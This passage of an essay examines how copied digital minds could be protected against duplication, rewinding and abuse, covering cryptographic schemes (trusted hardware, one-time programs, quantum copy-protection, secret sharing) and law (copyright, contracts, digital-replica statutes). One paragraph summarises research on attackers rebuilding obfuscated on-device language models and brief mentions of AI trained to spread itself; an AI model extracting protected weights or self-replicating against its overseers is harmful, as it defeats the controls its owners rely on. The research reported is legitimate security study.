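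The counter stops a mind from living two different futures, but the holder can still run the same one again by submitting the old "Good morning" with its old signature. The mind then lives through the same moment again and gives the same reply. This is useless to an interrogator, who learns nothing new, and to an employer with a new task, but a sadist could make a mind repeat its worst day a thousand times.

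The occupant can also make a copy on purpose by tying it to the public key of another trusted device. Anyone can use this key to check the device's signatures, and if the manufacturer has signed the key, the occupant knows the device is genuine. A trusted organisation could replace the device by signing each input over the network, but then every new input would have to make a round trip before the mind could react. In either case, the occupant has to trust someone the holder doesn't control.

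### When the trusted hardware breaks

A device like this has to resist its owner, who can spend as long as he likes attacking it. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds*, an essay on the Substack blog Splitting Infinity, concedes that attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware. It suggests open designs from several manufacturers, with independent inspection and physical shielding, which might deter all but the most dedicated attackers. It also calls for methods that use a little secure hardware to protect a lot of computation, as Christiano's counter would.

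Keeping the device small also limits the damage. A thief who extracts the signing key from Christiano's device can rewind the mind but still can't read it. By contrast, a LessWrong commenter proposes running the whole mind inside a secure chip and then blowing a fuse so that nobody outside can write to its memory. Another commenter points out that anyone who could still read that memory could copy the mind and run it elsewhere without the safeguards.

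AI companies face a similar problem when they let customers run a model on their own devices. A common approach uses a trusted part of the processor to disguise the weights before an ordinary graphics chip uses them, and then to correct the results. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) measures how well several such disguises resist attackers who try to rebuild the model. The paper's new disguise made the rebuilt model 27.4 percentage points less accurate in one test than an earlier scheme, ArrowCloak, did, with about the same overhead. This is progress for a company, because a thief with a less accurate copy is a weaker competitor. It would help a person much less, because even a partial leak of their memories may include a password.

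### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Christiano also considers a simpler device that holds two secrets and will reveal either one, but never both. The manufacturer gives each device a serial number and signs both secrets, one standing for 0 and the other for 1.

Before each step, the home has already chosen 100 of these devices. The holder submits an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step. The home computes a hash of the input and the list, which is a string of 100 zeros and ones that changes unpredictably if either changes. The holder must then get from the first device the secret that matches the first digit, from the second device the secret that matches the second, and so on. The home takes the step once it has checked all 100 secrets. If the holder rewinds and tries another input, he gets a different string, and at least one device would have to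 reveal its other secret.

100 devices would be too few for a real system. An attacker who varied unimportant details of his messages could expect to find two that give the same string after about 2⁵⁰ attempts, or 10¹⁵, which is within reach of large computers. With 256 devices, he would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Each step also uses up its devices, so the scheme would suit someone who answers a few messages a week much better than someone who talks to people all day. Even with only 100 devices per step, an hour's conversation with one exchange every ten seconds would use 36,000.

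Cryptographers had already used such devices to build one-time programs, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced in 2008. The user chooses one input and gets one output, after which the program is useless. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) notes that they could convert any program into this form with suitable hardware, assuming that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Without such hardware, one-time programs are impossible on an ordinary computer because, as Gupte and colleagues explain, the user can copy the program before running it, and rewinding also relies on copying.

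### Replacing the device with a quantum state

In general, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one may change it irreversibly. Christiano suggests using such a state in place of the trusted device. The home picks 100 functions that are hard to reverse, each of which gives the same output for two different inputs. For each function, the holder's quantum computer prepares a state that combines two such inputs, called a superposition. Measuring the superposition reveals one input and destroys the superposition, and finding both inputs is provably hard. The quantum computer can prove to the home that it still has the superposition.

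Before each step, the home sends encrypted instructions that irreversibly change these states into a new set. If the occupant wants to copy himself, the home expands the 100 states to 400, uses 200 to check that the quantum computer did this correctly, and gives each copy 100 of the remaining 200. Christiano puts the odds that this could work at 85% or more, but says an expert would have to work out the irreversible step.

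The protection starts only once the home has set up the quantum states, so anyone with an older copy of the mind could repeat the set-up as often as he likes and obtain a separate protected mind each time. The scheme also fails if an attacker has a quantum computer big enough to run the entire home in superposition, since he could then undo each step. Christiano expects such machines to exist eventually.

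In 2013, Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila showed that quantum states can't provide one-time programs for deterministic functions, which always give the same output for the same input. Reading an output that was certain in advance barely disturbs the state, so the user can note the answer, run the program backwards and try another input. Later researchers got around this for programs with unpredictable outputs, where keeping a random result prevents the user from successfully running the program backwards.

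Adding random words to every reply would not be enough to protect a mind. Gupte and colleagues explain that if some feature of the output is certain, an attacker can extract that feature for many inputs, however random the rest is. Suppose a man would always refuse a request but phrase his refusal differently each time. An attacker who could run him in superposition could read the "no", undo the step and ask something else. The answers most useful to an interrogator, such as a password, are usually the same every time.

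*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to formalising the single timeline. Its program keeps a hidden memory and moves forward one step at a time, like Christiano's controller. To take a step, the user needs a quantum token with a serial number. Anyone can make tokens, but not even their maker can produce two usable tokens with the same number. The user supplies the current state, a signature linking that state to the current token's number, a new input and the number of the next token. The program returns an output, the next state and a signature linking that state to the next token. To create a second future from the same state, the user would have to use one token on two inputs or forge a signature.

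The paper's motivating example is a powerful AI model. Owners usually restrict access to such a model by keeping it on their own server, which receives each question and returns only the answer. With the new scheme, customers could run the model on their own computer for a fixed number of steps, and then it would stop. A user can also send the program to someone else through ordinary messages, but doing so uses up the user's own token. A mind could move to another machine this way without leaving a working copy behind.

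The security proof assumes that the obfuscated part of the program is a perfect black box. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier impossibility results rule out the same guarantee for real program text, and they leave a weaker, achievable definition to future work. *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations* (2025) constructs one component, the underlying signatures, without the black-box assumption, though it still relies on obfuscation.

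Storage is another difficulty, since a mind might need its quantum token to last for decades. *Cryptography without Long-Term Quantum Memory and Global Entanglement* (2025) describes one-time programs that don't need long-term quantum memory. But Liu and colleagues point out that the scheme requires an interface that measures every query it receives, and that enforcing this requires additional assumptions about hardware.

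A related technique would tie a mind to one place. In *How To Track Qubits Through Space and Time* (Bartusek, Huang and colleagues, 2026), verifiers on either side of a location each send a random string and time the response. Only someone who holds a particular quantum state at that location can combine the strings and answer in time. The paper extends this to secret functions, so that a successful answer shows the function is computable there and nowhere else. Its proof also assumes ideal obfuscation, and it covers only functions that quantum copy-protection can protect.

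### Quantum copy-protection and imitation

Quantum copy-protection is less strict than a one-time program. The buyer of a protected program can run it as often as he likes, but, as *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) explains, he can't turn it into two programs that both work. A holder would need the original quantum state to run the mind, so he couldn't run it on a second machine at the same time. He could still rewind the mind on the machine he has, or alternate between two instances by loading each one's saved state in turn. Copy-protection would thus limit how much a pirate could run the mind, but it wouldn't guarantee that only one instance exists.

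Scott Aaronson introduced quantum copy-protection in 2009. His paper, reissued as *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011), notes that copy-protection is always impossible on ordinary computers. Quantum copy-protection is also impossible for learnable functions, which someone can reconstruct by studying their outputs for chosen inputs. Aaronson found a secure scheme for all other functions, but it depends on an idealised quantum black box, according to *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020).

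Ananth and La Placa (2020), in *Secure Software Leasing*, showed that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no real scheme can protect every unlearnable function. They also proposed a weaker form of protection. *A Note on Copy-Protection from Random Oracles* (2022) extended the result to a class of schemes that use a shared random function. The counterexamples are contrived programs unlike a mind, so these results don't prove that a mind is impossible to protect. But because they rule out a general method, anyone who wants to protect minds would need a proof that applies to minds in particular.

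So far, copy-protection has succeeded for much simpler programs, such as one that checks whether an input matches a hidden password. *Less is More* (2025) reports that earlier work had achieved it for some cryptographic functions even when the attacker starts with several copies. In the security test, a mathematical version of a cap on copies, an attacker with t copies tries to give t + 1 people working programs. *More is Less* (2026) constructs a scheme for unlearnable functions with a similar test for k copies, but it again relies on an idealised black box.

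It therefore matters whether a mind is learnable, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Christiano's post gives a reason to worry. An attacker could train an AI model on the messages a mind receives and the replies it gives, then use the model to predict how the mind would behave if rewound. A model that had already learned to imitate people in general might need surprisingly few examples. The commenter suggests passing every reply through software that removes traces of personality, or talking only to people who won't keep records, but he admits that both would make it hard to keep friends.

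Like a chatbot trained on a diary, an imitation of this kind is much less than a mindstate. It wouldn't know a password its subject had never revealed, so the mind would not count as learnable in the strict mathematical sense. But a good imitation of a receptionist might satisfy an employer, and a blackmailer could use an imitation to rehearse his threats before approaching the real person. Limits on copying the file don't prevent either use.

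### A public ledger instead of a trusted device

Another commenter would replace trusted hardware with a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers extend together and that is hard to forge. The em would live in one of Christiano's homes and refuse to run unless he could read the ledger and post to it. He would regularly post his name with a hash of his current state and a pointer to his previous post, then wait until others had added many blocks. He would stop if too many posts appeared under his name.

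This would limit the number of distinct copies. Two copies that have had different experiences post different hashes, so each can see that the other exists. Exact copies post the same hash and look like one, unless each has access to true randomness. A holder could show the em a fake ledger, but extending it takes computation, so the number of distinct copies he could deceive would depend on how much computation he paid for.

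An em could also use the ledger to tell how fast he was running, from the dates on the blocks, and to read about world events without relying on his holder. He could look up how holders had treated other copies, too. The ledger would thus give LoadBear the blacklist of holders that his Instrument lacks, provided he refused to work for anyone who denied him access to it.

The rule about stopping could backfire, however. Suppose a family of copies has agreed on a maximum of ten, and a thief starts an eleventh. All eleven would see too many posts and stop, including the ten authorised copies. A rival could therefore shut down the whole family by running one stolen copy. To prevent this, each authorised copy would need its own secret key, and someone would have to issue the keys.

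### Backups and deletion

A single timeline can also make backups useless, as a commenter on the LessWrong copy explains. Suppose a mind makes a backup in January and its holder loses the running copy in June. The January state requires the next input in its original sequence, and the device has already signed that input and every one since. To recover the mind, someone would have to replay six months of inputs exactly, with their signatures, which a hostile holder is unlikely to have saved.

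The same commenter suggests letting a backup run on new input if several trusted parties confirm that the running copy is lost. The person would still lose everything since the backup, which might be ten years of his life. A thief who deceived the trusted parties could also start a second copy. LoadBear made the opposite choice when he let strangers keep as many backups as possible. He can't also ensure a single timeline, because any stranger with a backup could start another.

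These schemes also can't prevent deletion. A holder who can't exploit a mind has no reason to harm it or to keep it. One commenter replying on LessWrong accepts this, arguing that an attacker who expected no benefit wouldn't run the mind in the first place, and that death may be better than slavery. The commenter who raised the problem would prefer an outside agency that regularly checks that every mind is still running and punishes hosts who can't show that theirs are. Such an agency would need legal powers as well as cryptography.

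The home might also become a prison if the only messages reaching it come from a kidnapper. The occupant can ignore them and live alone, or pause himself. He could invite friends in, but they would have to either trust him completely or bring homes of their own. Running one home inside another multiplies the slowdown, so if each home ran ten times slower, the inner one would run a hundred times slower.

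### Splitting the key between trustees

A far simpler scheme uses only ordinary encryption. The original encrypts the mindstate and divides the key among several trustees, so a copy can start only if enough of them agree. Adi Shamir published a standard method for dividing a key this way in 1979.

Suppose any three of five trustees should be able to recover a key, and the key is the number 7. The original chooses a curve that passes through 7 at x = 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + 3x². He gives each trustee the height of the curve at one of x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. These heights are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three of these points determine the curve, so the first three trustees, for instance, can calculate the key as 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Infinitely many curves of this type pass through any two of the points. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two trustees together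 learn nothing about the key.

The scheme protects the file against both dishonest trustees and lost shares. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three of the five are corrupt is about 0.12%. If each has a 10% chance of losing his share, the key becomes unrecoverable in about 0.86% of cases. These probabilities are invented, and real trustees under the same government might all obey the same order. The trustees can also set conditions for agreeing, such as a maximum number of copies or a visit from an inspector.

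The trustees' control ends once the copy starts. An ordinary computer must decrypt the mindstate to run it, and whoever controls that computer can then save the decrypted file. If each authorised start has a 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% after a hundred starts. Starting fewer copies reduces this risk, but adding trustees doesn't.

The trustees could instead release the key only into trusted hardware, or keep their shares and jointly sign every input, which would make them the outside party in Christiano's scheme. Both options are safer, but the first again relies on hardware that might break, and the second again adds a delay at every step.

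Once a decrypted file has escaped, the trustees can't stop it from being run by withholding a key, because it doesn't need one. Changing the key on every other copy doesn't affect it. Its holder can duplicate, run or rewind it, and can put it in a new encrypted container that only he can open. The original mind can't protect the escaped copy afterwards, because the home Christiano describes has to surround a mind before the holder gets the file. Anyone who wants to stop the holder has to find him and have some power over him, for example through a court order.

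## Third view: the law should control who may run a copy

Unlike a copy or his encryption, a court can seize a holder's computers, take his profits and send him to prison, whether or not he agreed to any terms. Bostrom and Shulman make a broad case for using these powers to protect digital minds, in a list of tentative propositions that they do not endorse outright. No country has a law of this kind, so an original who wanted to limit copies today would have to rely on contracts, copyright and new laws against deepfakes, which lawmakers wrote for other purposes.

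### Why regulate the making of minds?

Governments mostly let people decide for themselves whether to have children, and parents usually love their children. Bostrom and Shulman point out that firms and states making digital minds for profit may feel no such love for them. They therefore think the law should prevent the creation of minds that are unlikely to have good enough lives, whether because of how their holders will treat them or how their makers built them. The duty to consider a mind's welfare falls on its developer and on whoever starts a particular instance, so someone who ran a published mindstate could not leave that duty to the publisher.

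The mind's own approval isn't enough to justify running a copy, because its makers could engineer that approval. Bostrom and Shulman would prefer that nobody create a mind that will have a wretched life, even if it might be glad to exist. By this standard, LoadBear's open invitation to strangers would not be enough by itself.

They also worry about security. An attacker who deletes a population of digital minds and installs his own on the same machines keeps the economy running for himself, whereas an army that massacres a human population destroys the economy it wanted to capture. A thief can experiment on one stolen copy until he finds a psychological weakness, then exploit it in every other copy of the same person, so all the copies have a stake in preventing the theft of any one of them.

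Bostrom and Shulman compare limits on digital reproduction to campaign finance law, which may restrict how billionaires and corporations use their freedom of speech. In both cases, someone with an extraordinary capacity to exercise a freedom can use it to overwhelm everyone else.

If pirating a mind is like kidnapping, the law should treat the copy as a victim, along with the original. A studio can forgive someone who pirates its film or sue him for money, but the original can't forgive a crime on the copy's behalf. The comparison fits a running copy better than a stored one, which has no experiences. It also leaves unclear what should happen after a rescue. A kidnapped human can go home, but the original still has the copy's home, job and marriage. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child protective services, which would need a way to inspect private computers.

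Punishment might also fail to deter some digital minds. A copy that cares only about its group's goal may not mind deletion if other copies survive. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to aim penalties at the group's goals or at whoever created its members.

Critics of the *Propositions* object that ideas such as rights, consent and exploitation come from evolved animals, which hate servitude because of how their ancestors survived, whereas the makers of an AI choose what it will want. Suppose a political campaign trains bots to argue for its candidate, and they keep posting after he loses. Silence might feel to such a bot the way suffocation feels to a person, if it feels anything. A right to free speech would do little to solve this problem, because the campaign caused it by building a bot that wanted to post forever. Similarly, an AI trained to spread itself might suffer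 badly under a cap on copies, and its makers could best prevent this by training it differently.

The objection is much weaker for emulations, because an unedited copy of a human brain inherits human drives and would hate captivity for the same reasons as its original. Rules modelled on human rights therefore suit LoadBear far better than they suit a propaganda bot.

A further criticism applies to both. People keep agreements partly because nobody is overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else. Humans have a poor record with animals that can't retaliate, and the protection animals do get comes mostly from people who happen to care about them. A copy whose holder can pause him at will is in a similar position. His legal protection would last only as long as enough voters and officials wanted it, so it matters whether copies can vote.

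### Does a limit on votes punish the victim?

Bostrom and Shulman hold that how a being came to exist makes no difference to its moral status. They present their idea of reducing the political power of illegally mass-produced copies as compatible with this principle. They argue that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that there may be overriding practical reasons for a difference. Reducing the copies' political power would weaken the incentive to make them illegally and reduce their effect on everybody else.

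An election illustrates their concern. Suppose ten million people vote, and one side leads by 5.1 million to 4.9 million. The losing side can win by secretly starting just over 200,000 loyal copies if each has a full vote. It needs just over 400,000 if each illegal copy has half a vote, and just over two million if each has a tenth. Fractional votes therefore raise the cost of winning this way, but don't prevent it once copies are cheap. Giving the whole group of copies a fixed total, such as the single shared vote that Shulman and Bostrom considered elsewhere, removes the advantage of making more.

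The rule still burdens copies who did nothing wrong. The US Supreme Court considered a similar burden on children born outside marriage in *Weber v. Aetna* (1972). It struck down a Louisiana law that ranked these children behind others for compensation when their father died at work, reasoning that penalising children is an unjust and ineffective way to deter their parents.

A limit on the copies' votes is easier to defend than a limit on their wages, medical care or protection from abuse, because the votes are what the copier wanted. Compensating the children, by contrast, did not help a parent break a rule. The limit becomes harder to defend once the copies have lived apart for years and no longer vote alike. A fairer version might restore their votes gradually and penalise the copier for replication from the start.

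Even the fairer version has two problems. First, every digital mind might have to prove that it was made lawfully, and the thief would hold a victim's records. Second, copies without votes would find it harder to defend their other rights. Bostrom and Shulman say their principles against discrimination are mainly meant to keep digital minds from becoming an abused caste, and a permanent class of illegal copies with little political power could become one.

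### Why a contract doesn't reach a stranger

Present law offers more modest tools. A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If a laboratory promises an original that it will run only one copy and then runs ten, the original can sue the laboratory, but the contract gives the original no claim against a burglar who steals the file and runs a million copies.

*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an American case about a telephone directory sold on compact disc, involved almost the same problem. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheap consumer version and offered its listings online for a fee, although the licence in the box banned commercial use. The appeals court held him to the licence because he had used the disc after a chance to read the terms and return it. But Judge Frank Easterbrook added that the licence would not affect someone who found the disc in the street. Only copyright could restrain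 the finder, and the court assumed that copyright covered the search program but not the listings.

LoadBear could make everyone accept an agreement before downloading his mindstate, as software companies do. This would bind a person who downloaded it, but not a friend who later received a copy from them on a hard drive. The downloader could promise to pass the terms on, but once someone broke that promise, the people who received later copies would not be bound.

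Trade secret law covers somewhat more. In the United States, the owner of a secret can sue a person who acquires it knowing, or having reason to know, that someone else obtained it improperly. A closed clan could use this law against the buyer of a stolen mindstate if it had taken reasonable steps to keep the file secret. LoadBear gave up that protection by publishing his mindstate. The law protects a secret's commercial value regardless of how the copy feels.

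### How a licence reaches one

Copyright binds even people who have made no agreement with the owner, because it prohibits copying a protected work without permission, subject to certain exceptions. A licence grants that permission on the owner's terms, so someone who rejects the terms has no permission. Running a program usually involves copying it from storage into memory, which an American appeals court treated as copying under copyright law in *MAI v. Peak* (1993). The owner of a copy of a program may load it without asking, but this exception doesn't cover a thief, who doesn't own his copy.

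The owner's remedy for a broken licence depends on its wording. A condition limits the permission, for example by allowing the holder to run a file provided that he starts only one copy. A holder who starts a second is copying without permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. A mere promise, which American lawyers call a covenant, leaves the permission intact. If the holder breaks it, the owner can usually sue only for breach of contract, and must show what loss the breach caused.

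*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) applied this distinction to software that its authors gave away. Robert Jacobsen managed a project to write programs for controlling model trains. The licence let people modify and distribute the project's files provided that they credited the authors and identified any changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. A trial judge refused to order the company to stop, reasoning that it had at most broken a promise.

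The appeals court disagreed. It read the words "provided that" as creating conditions and held that authors who charge nothing can still have economic reasons to control how others use their work. Katzer later settled the case for $100,000. The ruling would be useful to anyone who publishes a mindstate for free, because a court might otherwise award them nothing when someone breaks a promise about its use.

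But copyright conditions probably can't protect a copy's welfare. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* for its users, in breach of the game's terms. Another appeals court held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term concerns something copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying or altering the work. The judges reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into infringement.

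If courts applied the same reasoning to mindstates, they would divide the terms of an instrument like LoadBear's roughly as follows.

| Term in the licence | What the holder does when he breaks it | Could the owner claim infringement? |
|---|---|---|
| Run at most ten copies | Loads the file an eleventh time | Probably |
| Never restore an earlier state without consent | Loads a saved version | Probably |
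| Never edit without consent | Makes an altered version | Probably |
| Never torture a copy | Sends a running copy painful input | Probably not |
| Let the copy contact an outside body | Cuts a connection | Probably not |
| Charge no unreasonable debt | Sends a bill | Probably not |

Copyright would thus be fairly good at enforcing a cap, which LoadBear doesn't want, but poor at enforcing the ban on torture. It would be better at enforcing his rules on editing and rewinding, although a holder can do a lot of harm without breaking either.

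The financial penalties also suit books and films better than minds. An American court can award up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement of a registered work, without proof of loss, but the limit applies to each work, and a thousand copies of one mind would count as one work. The holder who hid a thousand copies in the earlier example gained an extra $4.19 million a year, so he could pay the maximum every year and still keep about $4 million of it. An owner can instead claim the infringer's profits, which grow with the number of copies, but a sadist who copies a mind to hurt it makes no profits to claim.

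### Is a brain scan a copyrightable work?

All of this assumes that copyright covers the mindstate, but it probably doesn't cover one scanned from a brain. American copyright protects original works by human authors. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), another case about telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that effort alone doesn't make a work original and that the author must make at least a few creative choices.

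*Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) applied this rule to digital copies of physical objects. Meshwerks had measured Toyota's vehicles and built accurate three-dimensional models of them for advertising. The work took considerable skill, but the appeals court found nothing original in models meant to reproduce cars that Toyota had designed. A brain scan is also meant to reproduce its subject, and the more faithful it is, the weaker the claim to copyright. The manual that American copyright examiners use already lists X-rays and magnetic resonance images among its examples of material without a human author.

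Nobody wrote the contents of the brain either. Genes, accidents and experience shaped them, and the choices a person makes in life are not a written work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that copyright doesn't prevent others from duplicating a person's face or voice alone, so it would be odd if it protected the person's brain.

Some parts of a mindstate might qualify for copyright. A novelist who has composed a chapter in her head and agrees to a scan could argue that the scan records the chapter with her authority, and that copying the file copies the chapter. No court has considered such a claim. The software that runs the mindstate is easier to protect because programmers wrote it, but someone who holds a copy of the mindstate can run it on other software. Copyright in AI weights is also unsettled, because an automatic training process sets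 the numbers and people choose only the data and the method.

Ordinary property law may not help the original much. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), doctors had used cells from John Moore's spleen to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. California's highest court let him sue his doctor for failing to inform him, but refused to treat the cells as his property, so he had no property claim against the companies that later profited. An original whose clinic secretly kept a copy of his scan might likewise win against the clinic but have no claim on the file once someone else held it.

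A legislature could solve these problems by giving every person a right over their own mindstate. Lawmakers have begun to create similar rights over faces and voices.

### Laws on digital replicas

The U.S. Copyright Office defines a digital replica as a recording or image, made or altered by computer, that "realistically but falsely" depicts a person. American protection against such replicas varies by state. Some states protect only people whose identities have commercial value, many cover only advertising and other commercial uses, and some don't protect voices. The Office concluded in July 2024 that the country urgently needed a federal law covering everyone.

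It recommended letting people license their replicas but not sell the rights outright, because a young performer might otherwise lose control of her image for life. Licences would last perhaps five or ten years, after which the licensee could keep distributing the recordings it had already made but could not make new ones. This is a sensible compromise for a song, but if the same rule were applied to a mind, it would be unclear whether a copy started in the last week of the licence could go on running for a century.

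The main federal proposal is the NO FAKES bill. Members of both parties introduced its latest version in May 2026 (IPWatchdog, *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in June (Mondaq, *Senate Committee Advances Bill To Protect Name, Image, Likeness And Voice*). The committee also replaced the text (LegiScan, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026), so some details of the May version may have changed. The bill still had not passed in late November, when the head of the talent agency CAA called on Congress to act (TheWrap, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*).

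Under the bill, a living person could license the right to their voice and visual likeness but not transfer it. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses and last no more than ten years, according to Free Speech Coalition's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. The right would last ten years after death, and heirs could renew it five years at a time by showing recent authorised public use, according to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*. IPWatchdog gives an upper limit of 70 years. The previous version would have allowed the right holder, a minor's parent or guardian, and certain exclusive licensees to sue, according to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025*.

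Several states, including Tennessee, California and New York, already have laws on the subject. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's name, image and voice, including simulations of the voice. The right lasts for ten years after death, and then for as long as the heirs use it commercially. A record company with an exclusive contract can sue on a musician's behalf.

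California requires consent for commercial uses of a living person's voice or likeness. Since 2025 its protection has also covered digital replicas of dead people for 70 years after death, if their identities had commercial value. Its rules for employment contracts come closest to a limit on copying workers. A clause that lets a replica do work the person would otherwise have done is unenforceable unless it describes the intended uses reasonably specifically or a lawyer or union represented the person. New York has a similar contract rule and requires written consent for advertising and trade uses of a living person's likeness. It also gives the heirs of performers and other commercially valuable personalities control over their likenesses for 40 years after death.

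Denmark has proposed a right for everyone. Mondaq's *A New Sense Of Self* described an earlier draft that the government expected to take effect in March 2026, but no bill reached parliament before the general election. The culture minister introduced a new bill, L 49, on 8 October, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Does Owning Your Own Face Need a Law?*. Parliament sent it to a committee after a first reading on 22 October, and the government hoped it would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to RTV Slon's *Danska želi zabraniti AI lažne snimke građana*.

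The Danish bill would ban publishing realistic imitations of a person's appearance, voice or movements without their consent. Whoever published one would have to prove that the person had agreed. People could withdraw consent to future publication, though a contract might affect how this worked. The bill exempts satire and political criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger others.

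| Law or bill | Consent required | Can the person withdraw it? | Protection after death | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO FAKES (pending) | Written licence that describes the uses | It expires after at most ten years | Ten years, renewable up to 70 | Right holder, guardians and some exclusive licensees (2025 version) |
| Tennessee | Authorisation by the right holder | As the contract allows | Ten years, longer with commercial use | The person, heirs and some record companies |
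| California | Consent to commercial use, with extra rules for work contracts | As the contract allows | 70 years | The person, then heirs or other successors |
| New York | Written consent for advertising and trade, with extra rules for work contracts | As the contract allows | 40 years | The person, then heirs or other successors |
| Denmark (pending) | Consent to publication | Yes, for future publication, subject to contracts | 50 years | The person imitated |

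### Likenesses are not minds

None of these laws covers a mind as such. The NO FAKES definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Trademark Law Alert*, requires a realistic representation "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". A video of a person could break every law in the table even with no mind behind it. Someone who held a stolen copy of that person and had him answer customers' emails under another name would break none of them, because the copy has no voice or face.

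The bill might not cover a copy who speaks in his original's voice, and it would not give the copy a claim of his own in any case. It covers representations in which the "actual individual" did not perform or appear, or which materially alter a real performance. If the law treated a running copy as the same person as the original, the holder could argue that the individual did perform. If it treated him as someone else, he would count as a replica, and the original could sue over the voice.

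Laws on replicas also focus on publication. The U.S. Copyright Office recommended no liability for merely creating a replica, because private use is ordinarily harmless and may be part of an artist's experiments. Denmark's bill takes the same approach. This suits videos, which usually do harm when other people see them, but the worst things a holder can do to a copied mind happen in private.

Summaries of the NO FAKES Act differ on whether it covers producing a replica as well as distributing one. Mondaq's account of the committee vote describes liability for people who "produce or distribute" a replica. The sponsors' summary, in the press release *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, mentions only distribution. A law on copying minds would have to clearly cover making a copy, and also cover running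 one.

### Robin Williams's 25-year limit

Before his death in August 2014, the actor Robin Williams set a limit on the use of his likeness. According to 2015 press reports based on a trust document filed in court, he left the rights to his name, signature, photograph and likeness to the Windfall Foundation, a charity that his lawyers had set up. The document reportedly restricted commercial use of those rights until August 2039, 25 years after his death. Commentators said this would prevent anyone from licensing him for an advertisement or inserting him digitally into a new film. They also suggested a tax motive, since the American tax authorities had been demanding large sums from Michael Jackson's estate for the value of his image.

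The arrangement combines two legal tools, and Williams needed both. The trust binds the foundation, which could otherwise have licensed his image to a film studio that made a generous offer. California's law on dead celebrities gives the owner of the rights a claim against people the trust doesn't bind. Without that law, the owner would have had little to enforce against them.

Robin Williams's limit hasn't kept private individuals from imitating him. In October 2025 his daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her AI-generated videos of her father. Many such videos have no advertiser or studio behind them, and a foundation can hardly sue everyone who makes one.

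An original could copy the first half of this arrangement by leaving his mindstate to a trustee with instructions never to run more than one copy. A court could hold the trustee to that. For the second half, he would need a statute giving the trustee a claim against anyone else who ran the file, and no such statute exists. A likeness also can't object to the terms, whereas the one permitted copy might wake up and ask the trustee for company. (Whether the original may bind him at all is a separate question.)

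### Holders the courts can't reach

Enforcing even a well-written law requires someone to sue. The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledges that people who spread replicas may be anonymous or impossible to reach, so it would press online platforms to remove the material. The NO FAKES bill takes the same approach. A platform that received a notice would have to remove the replica promptly. If the person who posted it objected, the platform would restore it unless somebody sued within 14 days. The bill would also make it easier to obtain subpoenas for evidence.

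The federal Take It Down Act already requires websites to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a victim's request, and makes posting them a crime. But CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reports that a separate bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the makers was still stalled in the House ten months after the Senate passed it in January 2026. Copies could expect to wait longer for legal protection, because these victims are living people with votes, and some are members of Congress.

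Removal notices work against deepfakes because a deepfake has to appear somewhere before the public can see it. If a copy of a mind runs in a private building, nobody outside knows where to send the notice. A company that rents out computers could act on notices as a platform does, but only when the holder rents its machines. If the mind ran under the kind of encryption Christiano describes, even that company couldn't read what it was hosting.

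National borders create another gap. The Danish law would apply only in Denmark, according to TRT World's *Denmark eyes new law to ban AI deepfakes imitating citizens without consent*. CMS reports that the British government is still considering whether to create a right over digital likenesses. Copyright reaches much further because about 180 countries have joined the Berne Convention, a treaty that requires each member to protect works originating in the others. But the treaty does not protect a brain scan that doesn't count as a work.

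The holder of a mindstate can send it abroad as quickly as any other file, and can choose a country with no rules on copies. The original may win a judgment at home and find that no court abroad will enforce it. Bostrom and Shulman expect a related problem with groups of copies who share one goal. If such a group spreads its members over several countries, no state can stop it alone.

### A copy can't sue

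The courts would also have to decide whether the copy could bring a case. Normally only a legal person can, meaning someone or something the law treats as able to hold rights. Humans and companies are both legal persons. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), an American appeals court held that a monkey who had taken photographs of himself could not sue under the Copyright Act. In 2022 New York's highest court refused to treat an elephant named Happy as a person who could challenge her confinement in a zoo. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, but it is unclear whether a judge there would count an emulated human as AI.

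A copy would have a better argument for legal personhood than a monkey or an elephant. He could explain his case, remember having been a legal person, and point out that he thinks and feels as he did before the scan. But a judge who accepted this argument would also have to decide whether the copy owned the original's house. Courts might well leave such questions to the legislature rather than settle them one lawsuit at a time.

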